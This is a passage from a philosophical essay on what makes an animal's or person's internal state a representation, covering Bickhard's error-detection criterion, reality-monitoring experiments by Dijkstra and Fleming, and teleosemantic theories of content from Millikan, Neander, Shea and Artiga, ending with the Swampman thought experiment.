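3. A state that is about something is a representation, so the second state is a representation.
4. By premise 1, some consumer must recognise the second state as well. That takes a third state, which needs a fourth, and so on without end.
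5. An animal has only finitely many states.
6. Therefore no animal has any representations.

Premise 3 applies the definition of a representation, and step 4 applies premise 1 again. But step 5 leaves a gap, because a finite chain could loop, as when two states recognise each other. Bickhard (1993), in *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, gives a related argument about content that suggests why a loop wouldn't help. In Morse code, three dots stand for the letter S, but only because people who already understood the letter assigned the dots to it. One code can get its content from another, and that one from a third, but the chain has to end with something that has content of its own. If the last state, X, is also a code, we can say only that X represents whatever X represents, which gives it no content. Two states that recognised each other would have a similar problem, since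 each could be a representation only if the other already was.

Dennett breaks the inner user into simpler parts, but this stops the regress only if we reject one of the premises. If the simplest part recognises its input as a representation, the regress continues. If it doesn't, then either some states are representations that nothing recognises, which contradicts premise 1, or steps that represent nothing can add up to recognition, which contradicts premise 2.

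Ramsey rejects premise 1. His preferred example of a representation that needs no inner interpreter is an internal map or model. A mechanism can use such a structure to steer an animal because the structure's layout matches the layout of the surroundings, and the mechanism doesn't have to know that it is using a map. This stops the regress, but it replaces recognition with a kind of use, so we need to say which kinds of use are enough to make a structure a representation. That is the liberality problem again, so we need conditions like Butlin's and Ward's, in place of recognition, to distinguish representations from other states.

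Premise 1 could also be restricted to some representations. If only conscious states must be recognised, the state that recognises a conscious one need not be conscious itself. Nothing then has to recognise it, and the regress stops after one step. Lau's theory works roughly like this. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Charles Travis makes another restricted demand, that perceptual experience can justify beliefs through its content only if the subject can recognise that content. With these restrictions, recognition no longer explains what makes a state a representation.

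The remaining option is to reject premise 2. Perhaps a system can treat one of its states as possibly wrong without having a second state about the first. Bickhard has worked out this idea in the most detail.

### Errors that the system can detect

Most theories of content try to explain how a representation could be wrong. Bickhard, in *Interaction and Representation*, also requires that the system with the representation be able, at least potentially, to detect the error. He calls this the criterion of system-detectable error and offers it as a condition on original representation, meaning representation for the system itself and not just for an observer.

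He argues that a representation must be capable of being true or false *for the system*. Something can be "not in error" for a system only if it could also be in error for that system. He thinks an error the system could never detect would be an error only for an outside observer. He also argues that a system can use its mistakes to improve its representations only if it can detect them.

Bickhard uses this criterion against several rival theories, including Fodor's answer to the disjunction problem. Fodor proposed that a horse on a dark night sets off the "cow" state only because cows do, whereas cows would set it off even if horses never did. The state therefore represents cows. Bickhard replies that only an observer who already knows about the cows, the horses and the state could check which response depends on the other. He also gives the counterexample of a poison molecule, which can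 fit a receptor on a cell only because the receptor responds to a natural transmitter that the poison resembles. The dependence runs in one direction, as Fodor requires, but the cell doesn't misrepresent anything.

He makes the same complaint about Millikan. On her theory, a frog that snaps at a pebble is wrong because of the history that gave its fly detector a function. But the frog knows nothing about that history and can't compare it with what is happening now.

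Millikan can reply that the frog doesn't need to detect its own errors. A heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning whether or not the heart or the animal can detect it. A false representation could likewise be an error for the frog because it fails to serve the frog's needs. Bickhard's argument depends on reading "in error for the system" as "in error in a way the system can detect", and Millikan has no reason to accept this reading. The argument about learning is stronger, but it only covers animals that learn. Evolution could produce an innate detector and correct its faults over generations without giving any individual animal a way to notice them.

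Even if detectable error isn't necessary for every representation, Bickhard's account of how a system could detect errors offers a way to stop the regress. A frog might see both a fly and the shadow of a hawk. It can flick its tongue or jump into the water, so it needs some way of marking both actions as available before it starts either. Bickhard suggests that this works like a pointer in a computer, which picks out a stored item by its location. The steps are these:

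1. Pointers pick out the parts of the frog's control system that would carry out each action.
2. Further pointers link each action to the internal states that it should lead to, such as whatever state normally follows swallowing a fly.
3. The frog selects an action on the basis of these expected states.
4. After the action, the frog's control system either enters one of the expected states or doesn't.
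5. If it doesn't, this difference can affect what the frog does next.

None of these steps needs a state about another state. The frog's control system ends up in one internal condition or another, and its later behaviour depends on which. The frog doesn't compare its representation with the fly, because it could do so only by representing the fly again. For Bickhard, the content comes from what the surroundings must be like for the action to produce the expected result. The frog represents these conditions only implicitly, by relying on them.

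On this account, an animal's most basic representations can't distinguish between things that would never make a difference to the outcome of its actions. If swallowing a pebble put the frog in the same internal state as swallowing a fly, the frog's expectation would have come true and it would have made no error. Its state would be about something like small things it can swallow, rather than flies.

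### Whether simple animals detect their errors

Some simple animals seem to meet Bickhard's requirement. Rewards can change how a honeybee responds to a scent, so its future behaviour depends on whether a flight turned out as expected. But a cricket that steers away from ultrasound has no obvious way of finding out whether the sound came from a bat or a loudspeaker. Artiga counts AN2's firing as a representation, but Bickhard probably couldn't, unless the cricket has some further way to check.

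Bacteria are harder to classify. Bickhard borrows an example from the psychologist Donald Campbell, in which a bacterium swims forward while the concentration of sugar is rising and tumbles when it is falling. The bacterium corrects its course, but the falling sugar might show that its expectation has failed, or might just be another stimulus that triggers tumbling. If the bacterium can't mark an action as available without starting it, the second description seems better.

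The requirement may also be too easy to meet. Suppose a heating controller starts a boiler, waits for a signal that the room is warmer, and shows a fault light if no signal arrives within an hour. The controller is set up to receive a particular internal result and registers when that result fails to occur. Bickhard could appeal to his account of function, on which a part serves a function when it helps a system to maintain itself. Organisms must constantly maintain themselves to survive, whereas the controller does nothing to maintain itself. But this reply makes the account depend on the system having something at stake, and not only on its detecting errors.

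Bielecka and Marcinów (2017), in *Mental Misrepresentation in Non-human Psychopathology*, accept the requirement but find two problems with Bickhard's version. First, an action can fail even though the representation behind it was correct. A frog may be right about a fly that a bird then snatches. If failure counts as evidence of error, the frog will conclude that it was wrong, when it would do better to snap at the next fly in the same way. They consider the reply that the frog had implicitly represented that no bird would interfere, but reject it because the frog would then have to represent every condition that might affect the outcome.

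They propose that the system should instead check its information for consistency. If a frog's ears indicate a fly and its eyes indicate a bumblebee, something is wrong, and the frog can trust whichever sense is more reliable. (They stress that the details of their frog examples are made up.) This check separates false representations from bad luck, but it doesn't guarantee truth, since two senses can agree and both be wrong. An animal with only one source of information about something can't run the check at all.

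The second problem is delusion. Imagine a dog that constantly hallucinates a fly and has permanently lost the ability to correct the mistake. If representation requires detectable error, the dog's state is not a representation, so the dog isn't misrepresenting anything. Bielecka and Marcinów find this unacceptable and use Millikan's notion of function to avoid it. The dog's representational system evolved partly to detect errors, and it still has that function even though it can no longer perform it.

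Bielecka and Marcinów apply the same idea to Gus, a polar bear in New York's Central Park Zoo who swam in figures of eight for 80 per cent of his waking hours. This fell to 10 per cent after his keepers gave him barrels to play with. They suggest that Gus might have represented his swimming as a way to escape and failed to correct this error. They acknowledge that such hypotheses are hard to confirm. Boredom would explain the effect of the barrels just as well.

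Their revision makes the requirement more plausible, but Bickhard can't accept it and keep his main objection to Millikan, which is that evolutionary history makes no difference to what a system can do now. If the dog's states are representations because its ancestors could detect such errors, then whether a state is a representation depends partly on history, and an individual can have representations whose errors it can't detect.

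### Telling what we see from what we imagine

A system that can check its expectations against results still has to distinguish the states that are meant to describe the present from those that aren't. *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026) explains why this is hard for brains like ours. Someone who wants to know whether a couch will fit through a door can imagine turning it. To get the right answer, they have to use what they have learned about how objects look and move. A brain could keep a complete copy of this knowledge in a separate system for imagination, but that would be wasteful. Copying only the picture of the couch would not be enough, just as a photograph of a video game can't show what happens next.

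Brains seem to reuse the perceptual system for imagination. Brain scans and single-cell recordings show that perceptual areas become active during imagery. This gives imagination access to what the perceptual system has learned, but the same activity can mean either that a couch is in the doorway or that the person is only imagining it there.

Sensory detail and voluntary control can help distinguish imagination from perception, but neither is always reliable. Imagined scenes usually contain less sensory detail than real ones, but some tasks require us to imagine fine detail. We usually control what we imagine, but images also come to mind involuntarily, and we also control perception when we pay attention. Dijkstra and colleagues conclude that the brain probably weighs several cues together. Psychologists call distinguishing imagination from perception "reality monitoring". Samuel Gershman's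 *The Generative Adversarial Brain* notes that in an older usage, this term applied only to memories, and "reality testing" applied to perception.

In a classic 1910 experiment, Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects onto it. They all mistook the pictures for their own imagery. Later results were mixed. Gershman cites one study in which imagery made people less sensitive to real stimuli and another in which it helped people detect them. Repeated trials are a problem for this kind of experiment because people start looking for a real picture once they know one might appear.

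In 2023 Nadine Dijkstra and Stephen Fleming avoided this problem by testing each person only once. Ten times in a row, online volunteers looked at flickering visual noise, imagined stripes tilted to the left or right, and rated the vividness of their imagery from 1 to 5. On the tenth trial, without warning, real stripes slowly appeared until they were just visible. For some people the real stripes had the same tilt as the imagined ones, and for others they were at right angles to them. The volunteers then said whether there had really been stripes on the screen.

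Dijkstra and Fleming used the results to compare three models. Let X be the signal from the screen, V the signal from imagination, and α the weight the brain gives to the screen. The two signals can add or cancel out only when the tilts match. In each model, the person judges the stripes to be real if a quantity P is above a fixed threshold.

- If the brain keeps the sources separate, P depends only on X, and the vividness of imagery depends only on V.
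- If the brain explains away whatever it is trying to imagine, as Perky's result suggests, then P = αX − V.
- If the brain mixes the sources, then P = αX + V, and this total also determines how vivid the imagery seems.

On the first model, it makes no difference whether the tilts match. On the second, people should be less likely to judge that matching stripes are real. On the third, they should be more likely to, and those who do should also rate their imagery as more vivid.

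The results fitted the mixing model. Of the 272 people in the analysis, 146 saw matching stripes and 126 saw stripes at right angles. In the matching group, 41 per cent judged the stripes to be real, compared with 25 per cent in the other group. People in the matching group who thought the stripes were real rated the vividness of their imagery at 3.12 on average, while those who thought they had only imagined them rated it at 2.16.

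Some of them may have rated the vividness of the real stripes by mistake, so Dijkstra and Fleming ran a second experiment with 339 people and no real stripes. Those who wrongly reported stripes still gave higher vividness ratings than the others, 2.8 against 2.29. This is hard to explain if people simply misunderstood the question.

After practising with real stripes, 55 per cent of the people in the first experiment changed their judgement of what they had seen, mostly from "imagined" to "real". The researchers report that the overall pattern was similar with the revised answers. They also reanalysed brain scans from 35 people and found three regions, all outside the visual areas, whose activity tracked both how vivid an imagined picture was and how visible a real one was. A program trained to predict one from this activity could also predict the other, but it was right only 52 or 53 per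 cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

If the brain mixes the two sources, it is surprising that we don't confuse them more often. Dijkstra and Fleming argue that imagery is usually too weak to cross the threshold because it lacks input from the eyes. They suggest that Perky's volunteers may have had a higher threshold, since people in 1910 had little reason to suspect a hidden projector.

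Dijkstra's group looked for the threshold in the brain in a study published in 2025. They scanned 26 people who were imagining tilted stripes while looking for real ones, which appeared on half of the trials. Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality* reports that people again said they saw a pattern more often when it matched the one they were imagining, even if it wasn't there. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region low on the side of the brain, predicted whether they would judge a pattern to be real, even when they had only imagined it. The group calls this activity a "reality signal" and thinks it combines input from perception and imagery. They propose that the anterior insula, a region further forward, then compares the signal with a threshold and produces a yes-or-no decision.

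Nakamura and Lau (2025), in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, also describe the finding as higher regions monitoring signals in the fusiform gyrus. But the scans show only that the activity and the judgements are correlated. Dijkstra told Scientific American that her group plans to stimulate the fusiform gyrus, which is technically very difficult, to see whether this makes things seem more or less real.

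Recordings from single neurons make the division of labour less certain. Fleming and Dijkstra (2026), in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, discuss recordings by Wadia and colleagues from the ventral temporal cortex, the area that includes the fusiform gyrus. About 40 per cent of the neurons were active in both perception and imagery, and Fleming and Dijkstra think the true overlap is probably larger. Yet a decoder could distinguish perceived from imagined objects using only a small number of neurons. The visual brain may therefore contain enough information to tell them apart without help from higher regions. That doesn't show that the brain uses it, since a decoder can pick up differences that nothing downstream responds to.

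These experiments bear on how people tell what the world contributes to their experience from what they contribute themselves. This ability, reality monitoring, sorts some representations from others. Someone who imagines a couch is representing a couch, and can be right or wrong about whether it will fit through the door. None of the experiments tests whether a consumer can tell representations from states that represent nothing. A creature that never imagined anything would have little use for reality monitoring but could still represent what was in front of it. The experiments therefore leave open what makes a state a representation.

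### Lau's theory of conscious perception and a rival

Lau gives reality monitoring a larger role by using it to explain why some perceptions are conscious. Michel calls Lau's proposed mechanism the *discriminator* and places it between perception and belief. The name comes from a machine learning method in which one network generates artificial examples and another learns to tell them from real ones. In the brain, the sensory systems are the generators, and the discriminator determines whether their activity reflects the world, reflects something like imagination or memory, or is only noise. Its most important cue is probably the strength of the signal relative to noise, but Michel expects it to use others, including whether the signal changes with the person's intentions.

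Suppose that activity in the visual system represents a red dot. The discriminator produces a pointer to that representation, rather than a second representation of the dot, and attaches a verdict. In words, the verdict would be something like "the state at address 101 reflects the world right now" or "the state at address 101 is internally generated". The systems that form beliefs can then follow the pointer to access what the state represents. If the verdict is that the state reflects the world, the person feels a strong pull to believe that there is a red dot, and the pull persists even if someone tells them there isn't one. If the discriminator produces no pointer, the visual system still represents the dot, but the person doesn't consciously see it.

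Bickhard and Michel both borrow the idea of a pointer from computing but use it differently. Bickhard's pointers select possible actions and represent nothing, which is how he avoids the regress. In Lau's theory, the pointer and the verdict together form a higher-order representation, a representation of another mental state. This is close to recognising a representation as a representation, but it is harmless because Lau doesn't use it to explain what makes the visual state a representation. The theory also doesn't require anything to monitor the discriminator's output.

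Michel also cites evidence that the brain has such a mechanism. In one study, people's performance on reality-monitoring tasks correlated with the size of the paracingulate sulcus, a fold towards the front of the brain. This supports a role for frontal areas in reality monitoring, but it doesn't show that reality monitoring makes perception conscious. Dijkstra's results are also consistent with the view that people consciously see or imagine the stripes first and only then judge whether they are real.

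Fleming's higher-order state space theory is a rival to Lau's. On both theories, consciousness depends on the brain's evaluation of its own perceptual states. According to *How does your brain know what's real?* (Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues, 2026), Lau proposes a signal dedicated to reality monitoring, whereas on Fleming's theory the main cue is how vivid the perceptual state is. The 2023 experiments fit Fleming's theory most directly, since a single measure of strength explained both the reality judgements and the vividness ratings. They don't rule out Lau's theory, because signal strength is also the most important cue for the discriminator it proposes. The theories differ over whether the brain has a further signal that marks the source of an experience however vivid it is.

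Ekhlasi and colleagues are looking for that signal in a collaboration designed to test the competing theories against each other. They took two public sets of brain scans from people who had seen and imagined objects, and used machine learning to align the activity patterns in the two conditions. They then looked for regions where the patterns differed between conditions but aligning them did not make it easier to tell which object the person had in mind. Such a region might register whether an object is real but not which object it is. They found candidates in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, the dorsal parietal cortex and the left ventral occipital cortex. These regions could still be responding to vividness, since imagined objects are usually less vivid than real ones, and the group has yet to test whether the signal remains when vividness is held constant.

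## How use fixes what a representation is about

Teleosemanticists who start from use try to determine what a state is about from what a downstream system does in response to it, and from the conditions in which that response has helped. The system can also filter noise out of the state, or work out whether it came from the eyes or the imagination, but we can't learn what the state is about from those abilities.

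### Millikan's recipe

Given a producer and a consumer that natural selection or learning has fitted to each other, Millikan's theory lets us find out what a state is about in three steps:

1. Find the consumer, the system that responds to the state.
2. Find out what past selection favoured the consumer for doing when the state occurs.
3. Look at the past occasions on which the consumer succeeded in doing this, and find the condition that explains why it succeeded. That condition is the content.

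The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the recipe with beavers. When a beaver notices danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive for cover. The diving beavers are the consumers. Selection favoured diving at the sound of a splash because it helped beavers escape danger, which it could do only when danger was present. So the splash means that there is danger nearby at that time.

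Millikan applies the recipe to whole sets of signals, which lets her explain more complicated contents. A honeybee that has found nectar performs a waggle dance, and the direction and length of the dance affect where other bees fly for food. These flights have succeeded when the nectar was in the place that matched the dance. This correspondence gives a rule that assigns a content to every possible dance, including dances no bee has performed.

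The occasions that matter in step 3 are the ones that helped the behaviour spread or persist, even if they were rare. Millikan calls the way the consumer succeeded on those occasions "Normal", with a capital N, by which she doesn't mean usual. We also have to ignore background conditions. Diving wouldn't have saved any beavers without gravity, but the splash isn't about gravity. Millikan excludes these conditions by using the least detailed explanation of the consumer's success. Other philosophers add that content should include only conditions specific to the signal, which rules out gravity because it is there whether or not a beaver splashes.

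The recipe also has a version for directive representations, in which the consumer's function is to make the world match the content, according to *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*. For example, a motor command would be about grasping a cup because the motor system's function is to respond to the command by grasping the cup.

In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) states the descriptive version more compactly. Suppose a consumer responds to a representation R with behaviour B, and the consumer's purpose is to achieve an end E. Then R represents C, the condition that ensures B achieves E. In the vervet case, R is the eagle alarm, B is looking up, E is survival and C is the presence of an eagle. Papineau says the call would still mean "eagle" even if monkeys often gave it for fast clouds and low aeroplanes, because the monkeys that hear it respond in a way that is appropriate to eagles. He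 thinks the same account applies inside a monkey's head, with the visual system as producer and the motor system as consumer.

Papineau keeps the idea that a representation's meaning depends on how someone interprets it, but he takes interpretation to be a kind of action. A monkey that looks up when it hears the alarm call has interpreted the call as meaning "eagle", and it doesn't need a further thought about eagles to do so. This avoids the regress of inner users.

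The end E can be more specific than survival. A heart that pumps has done its job even if the lungs fail to put oxygen in the blood, and a person's thirst has done its job once they drink, even if the water does them no good. So the state that guides a thirsty person to a drink is about water. Papineau also considers a thirsty monkey that sets off for a dried-up stream and finds a pool on the way. The monkey's thirst achieves its end by luck, but its belief about the stream is still false, because the belief had the function of fitting the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream.

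The account is clearest in simple cases where one state leads to one kind of behaviour. It is harder to apply to human beliefs, since we rarely act on one belief at a time. Someone who goes to the fridge for food relies on beliefs about what is in it, where it is and whether they can walk there. In earlier work, Papineau first assigned truth conditions to sets of beliefs and then compared sets to isolate the contribution of each belief. But the Stanford entry points out that even a person whose beliefs are all true can fail, because of background conditions they have no beliefs about.

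### An alarm that is usually wrong

We can see how this works with numbers. Imagine a small animal on 100 occasions, and suppose that a predator comes on 10 of them. The animal has an internal alarm state that occurs on 9 of these occasions, and also on 27 occasions when there is only a harmless shadow. Fleeing costs the animal 1 unit and always works, while capture costs it 20. We can compare three ways of behaving:

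| What the animal does | Flights | Captures | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flees when the alarm state occurs | 36 | 1 | 36 + 20 = 56 |
| Always flees | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Never flees | 0 | 10 | 200 |

Selection would favour animals that heed the alarm, although it coincides with a predator on only 9 of 36 occasions. Compared with never fleeing, each of the 9 flights from a predator saves 19 units and each of the 27 flights from a shadow wastes 1, so heeding the alarm is better by 171 − 27 = 144 units. All of the benefit comes from the flights from predators, so by step 3 the state means "predator", and it is false on the other 27 occasions. If content depended on what the state most often coincides with, the alarm would mean "shadow" instead.

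Papineau makes the same point by imagining vervets whose eagle alarms are mostly false. He compares the alarms to sperm, whose function is to fertilise eggs even though nearly all of them die without doing so. A trait can be worth having even if it usually fails to perform its function, as long as success is valuable enough.

On Millikan's recipe, the alarm means that a predator is present, because the flights that saved animals did so because there was a predator, whatever the odds had been. One might object that the alarm means something weaker, such as "a predator is likely enough to be worth fleeing". Fleeing is worthwhile on average whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 20, and the chance when the alarm occurs is 1 in 4, so all 36 alarms would be correct on this reading. The weaker reading explains well why the animal should heed its alarm, but Millikan's recipe fixes content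 by what explains the consumer's success on the occasions when it succeeded.

Now suppose that in a related species, which lives in a desert, the same state has the same causes but is used by a different system, which makes the animal walk to the dark patch and lie down in it. Selection favoured this system because it kept the animal cool. On 27 occasions the shadow comes from a rock or a bush and the animal cools down, but on the other 9 it comes from a moving predator and is gone too soon to cool the animal. In this species the state means "shade" and is right three-quarters of the time. Its causes and correlations are the same as before, so the difference in meaning comes from the different consumer.

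On Millikan's theory, the state's content wouldn't change immediately if we rewired an animal's brain to connect the state to a shade-seeking system instead of an escape system. The new connection would first need a history of success, through natural selection or learning.

### Whether the producer matters too

According to the Stanford entry, Millikan rejects the view that consumers alone determine what a signal represents, although the alarm example might suggest it and many readers have attributed it to her. Her later work gives producers more importance. Stegmann (2009), in *A Consumer-Based Teleosemantics for Animal Signals*, argues that many animal signals lack the cooperation between producer and consumer that Millikan requires. He proposes that consumers alone make a signal a representation and determine its content, so one signal can mean different things to different consumers.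 A mating call, for example, might mean "mate" to a female and "food" to a predator that listens for it.

Fireflies pose a problem for theories on which representation requires cooperation. *Photuris* females imitate the flashes with which *Photinus* females answer courting males, and they eat the males that come. Withrington, in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, takes these flashes to be false signals, but notes that philosophers disagree about whether Millikan can say so, because the predator and its victim have no history of cooperating. A consumer-based view avoids this difficulty. The male's response evolved because such flashes usually came from females ready to mate, so to him the flash means that a female is ready to mate, whoever makes it. Artiga, in *Signaling without Cooperation*, defends the standard view that representational systems must cooperate.

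Stegmann's view also makes the liberality problem worse. Millikan can exclude clouds because they have no producer, but if consumers alone make something a representation, dark clouds seem to represent rain to any animal that has evolved to take shelter when it sees them. Stegmann would have to either accept this or restrict what kinds of things can be signals.

The philosopher Karen Neander looks instead at what the producer responds to. Her main example, a frog snapping at a passing fly, is also the standard test case for theories of content. Lettvin and colleagues showed in 1959 that a frog will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move, but will leap at almost any small object that moves like an insect. In the frog's normal surroundings, the state that triggers the snap correlates with flies, with food, and with small dark moving things. On Millikan's theory, the state means "frog food",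 because catching flies has helped frogs only by feeding them.

Neander thinks it means "something small, dark and moving". The frog's visual system can't detect whether something is nutritious, so selection can't have favoured it for responding to nutrition. On her theory, a sensory state R represents C if it meets two conditions:

- Selection favoured the sensory system for producing R in response to C.
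- If selection also favoured producing R in response to something closer to the sense organs, such as the light that C reflects, it did so because this was a means of responding to C.

The second condition prevents the frog's state from being about light, because the system responds to the light in order to respond to the object, not the other way round.

Neander's theory still allows for mistakes. A frog with a damaged thalamus will snap at an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs, which are neither small nor dark. But a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet makes no mistake, because the pellet is small, dark and moving. In the alarm example, if the animal's eyes can't distinguish predators from the 27 harmless shadows, the state would mean something like "dark shape" on Neander's theory, and all 36 alarms would be correct. It would also mean the same thing in the species that uses it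 to find shade. Her theory can't explain why we call 27 of the alarms false, though she could reply that we are describing how useful the alarms are to the animal, not what its visual system represents.

Neander's reply fits the way many scientists explain vision, since they usually assume that the brain represents an object's visible features before it represents what the object is good for. Her reply also avoids implausibly detailed contents. Infected flies never helped a frog to survive, so Millikan's theory might seem to imply that the frog represents "food that is not infected". On Neander's theory the frog can't represent this, because its eyes don't respond to infection.

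Paul Pietroski makes a similar objection to Millikan with imaginary creatures called kimus. A mutation gives some kimus a state that red things cause. They enjoy being in this state, so they climb a hill every morning to look at something red. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means that no snorf are nearby. But these kimus would happily walk into a crowd of snorf to look at a red flag, and might not recognise a snorf standing in front of them. Millikan accepts the result, and asks how else a tortoise could think about food, since it can't see nutrition. Carolyn Price defends Millikan by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than looking at something red. Her defence assumes that content should make behaviour rational, which is doubtful for such simple states.

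Withrington extends these objections to real animal signals. Climbing a tree has saved vervets only from leopards that were hunting, so on Millikan's account a leopard alarm should mean something like "hungry leopard". Yet vervets can't tell whether a leopard is hungry, and scientists who study vervets say only that the call is about leopards or similar predators. Millikan replies that a representation can't have such a specific content unless its producer is sensitive to signs of what it represents. Withrington answers that if sensitivity is just correlation, the calls that mattered for selection did correlate with hungry leopards.

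Withrington therefore requires the content to be something that *causes* the producer to make the signal, as well as explaining the consumer's success. When several things meet both requirements, he chooses the one most directly connected to the benefit. A frog gets food by catching flies, and catches flies by catching small moving objects. Being nutritious doesn't make the frog's detector fire, but Withrington argues that being a fly does, because a fly's body and behaviour produce the movement that the frog sees. Being a fly is also more directly connected to feeding the frog than being a small moving object is, so on his account the state means "fly".

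This matches what scientists say about frogs, which Withrington takes to be the best independent test. He points out that the researchers Neander cites describe frogs and toads as recognising prey by its size and movement. But if deeper causes can be part of the content, it is hard to exclude nutrition. The muscle that moves a fly's wings is also part of what makes the fly nutritious. Withrington could say that the muscle makes the detector fire because it contracts, not because the frog can digest it. He would then need to explain why the same reasoning doesn't exclude being a fly, since a pellet on a thread can make the detector fire just as well.

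### Shea's account

Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), combines what a system achieves with the information it relies on to achieve it. He limits his theory to subpersonal states and tests it on examples from cognitive science. Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, sets out his definitions. An outcome is a *task function* of a system if it meets both of these conditions:

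- The outcome is robust across a range of inputs and external conditions.
- Natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to keeping the organism alive has stabilised it, or else someone has designed the system to produce it.

A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't meet the first condition. If it also closes them when the light changes, it just about does.

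The system must also have internal states with an exploitable relation to the world, and it must process them in a way that helps it perform the task. One such relation is correlation. Another is structural correspondence, in which relations between internal states match relations between things outside, as on a map. For example, place cells that fire together stand for places that are close together, and a rat uses this to work out routes. On Shea's account, the cells' joint firing therefore represents that the places are near each other.

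A state usually correlates with many things. To determine what the state represents, Shea chooses the correlation that plays an *unmediated* role in explaining how the system performs its task. The firing of the frog's cells correlates with little black things, but this explains how the frog gets fed only if we add that little black things are usually food. The correlation with nutritious flying objects explains it without that addition, so Shea concludes that the firing represents a nutritious flying object.

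The alarm in the example raises the probability of a predator from 10 to 25 per cent, which directly explains how the animal survives by heeding it. The alarm's correlation with dark shapes explains the animal's survival only if we add that some dark shapes are predators. Shea's theory therefore gives the same result as Millikan's, provided that the animal's escapes are robust enough to count as a task function. But Shea counts the information that reaches the consumer as part of what determines content, while Millikan originally used only the condition for the consumer's success.

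### Choosing between properties that go together

Artiga distinguishes two kinds of indeterminacy in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*. *Horizontal* indeterminacy concerns how far along the causal path the content lies. A frog's state could represent a fly, or the pattern of light the fly casts on the frog's retina. *Vertical* indeterminacy concerns which property of a single thing the state represents, such as being a fly, being small or being nutritious.

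Artiga thinks Millikan's recipe solves the horizontal problem. A pattern of light can't feed a frog, so it isn't the condition that explains why snapping succeeded. But the recipe doesn't solve the vertical problem, because the fly's size and its nutrients both help explain the success.

Artiga's solution builds on an idea of Martínez's. Properties like being small and being nutritious could shape evolution together only because something keeps them together, and Martínez suggests that the state represents the whole cluster. Artiga objects that some things we want to say animals represent, such as redness, may not be clusters of this kind. He proposes instead that the state represents whichever property in the set P, given by Millikan's recipe, best explains why the others occur together.

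His example is a group of neurons that dragonflies use for hunting. These neurons are silent until a small target moves in a particular direction across the right part of the visual field, and their firing steers the dragonfly so well that it catches its prey about 95 per cent of the time. Suppose for simplicity that dragonflies eat only mosquitoes. Then the set would be

P = {mosquito, small, flying, nutritious, not poisonous}

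Being a mosquito explains why something is small, can fly and is nutritious. Being small doesn't explain why something is nutritious, and being nutritious doesn't explain why it can fly. So the neurons represent a mosquito. By the same method, honeybees that collect water to cool their nests represent water, because being water explains why the stuff is liquid, evaporates and cools things.

Real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects. Being a mosquito doesn't explain why something is an aphid, so no single property explains all the others. The content therefore becomes "a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper", and so on. Artiga thinks this is acceptable and that "bug" is a good enough approximation in English.

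The method depends heavily on which properties are in the initial set. A mosquito's genes explain its size and wings at least as well as its being a mosquito does, but nobody thinks dragonflies represent genes. Artiga could reply that genes were never in the set, because we don't need to mention them to explain why catching mosquitoes feeds a dragonfly. But it isn't clear that we need to mention mosquitoes either, since it is enough for the dragonfly's digestion that what it caught was food.

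It is also unclear why the property that holds the others together should be the content. Artiga argues that attributing content is a compact way to explain things, and that his method finds the most explanatory property. If we say that a toad represents a fly, for instance, we can explain why it reacts to small moving shadows, catches small objects and digests what it catches. He also argues that his contents fit common sense and science, but he admits that people disagree about which contents are right. His proposal shows that a use-based theory can give determinate contents. It is less clear that use itself determines those contents, since a dragonfly would do just as well on mosquitoes as on any other food it could catch.

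### Swampman

Except for Stegmann's, which may be more flexible, these theories usually rely on past selection or learning. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, creating an exact physical copy of him. Swampman would walk and talk like Davidson but would have no evolutionary history and never have learned anything. On the standard view of functions, no part of him would have a function, so none of his states would be about anything. Many philosophers find this absurd, since he would seem to see, remember and plan.

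Millikan accepts that Swampman has no representations and argues that this isn't a problem for her theory. Scientists study what she calls real kinds, whose members are alike for some underlying reason. Humans are alike because they share a history, but Swampman resembles them only by accident. He therefore isn't a member of the human species, and for the same reason his states aren't representations, however closely they resemble human ones.

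Shea's theory has a less drastic result because the history it requires can be very recent. Learning from feedback counts, and so do contributions to an organism's survival. As Egan notes, Swampman would have no representations when he first appeared, but he could start to have them once he had begun to interact with his surroundings.

Richmond, in *What really lives in the swamp?*, agrees with Millikan that we can't simply assume Swampman has representations, but he thinks the thought experiment is useful for testing scientific explanations. Researchers can test whether a brain area contributes to an ability by removing the area and seeing whether the ability survives. Similarly, we can imagine that a fact used in an explanation is absent and ask whether the explanation still works.

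Richmond imagines sending Davidson to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman to another, without telling either laboratory which one it has received. Both laboratories study their subject's memory, perception and navigation, and both explain these abilities in terms of representations. Richmond sees no reason why the laboratory with Swampman would do worse. Its models would predict behaviour just as well and be just as useful in medicine. If so, explanations that appeal to representations don't depend on selection history, and we shouldn't define representation in terms of it.

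Brain experiments of this kind can mislead when another area takes over from the missing one, so Richmond asks whether anything could take over from Swampman's missing history. The obvious candidate is recent learning, but Richmond replies that we could test Swampman sooner, leaving him less time to learn. He adds that if a few hours of learning were enough, teleosemanticists would have to explain why their theories include evolution at all.

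Millikan could reply that representations are meant to explain success, and that without a history Swampman has nothing to succeed at. Richmond answers that we can describe success without mentioning selection, for example as reaching a place more often than by chance. The alarm example partly supports him, because what the animal loses by fleeing or being caught depends on its present circumstances. We could therefore apply the third step of Millikan's recipe to the next 100 occasions instead of past ones and still get "predator".

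This suggests that Swampman is a greater problem for the appeal to history than for the appeal to use. But a theory that leaves out history has trouble with an alarm that is broken from birth. Past selection gives us a reason to say that the alarm *should* occur when a predator is near, but the alarm's current effects do not.

### Whether the theorist chooses the content

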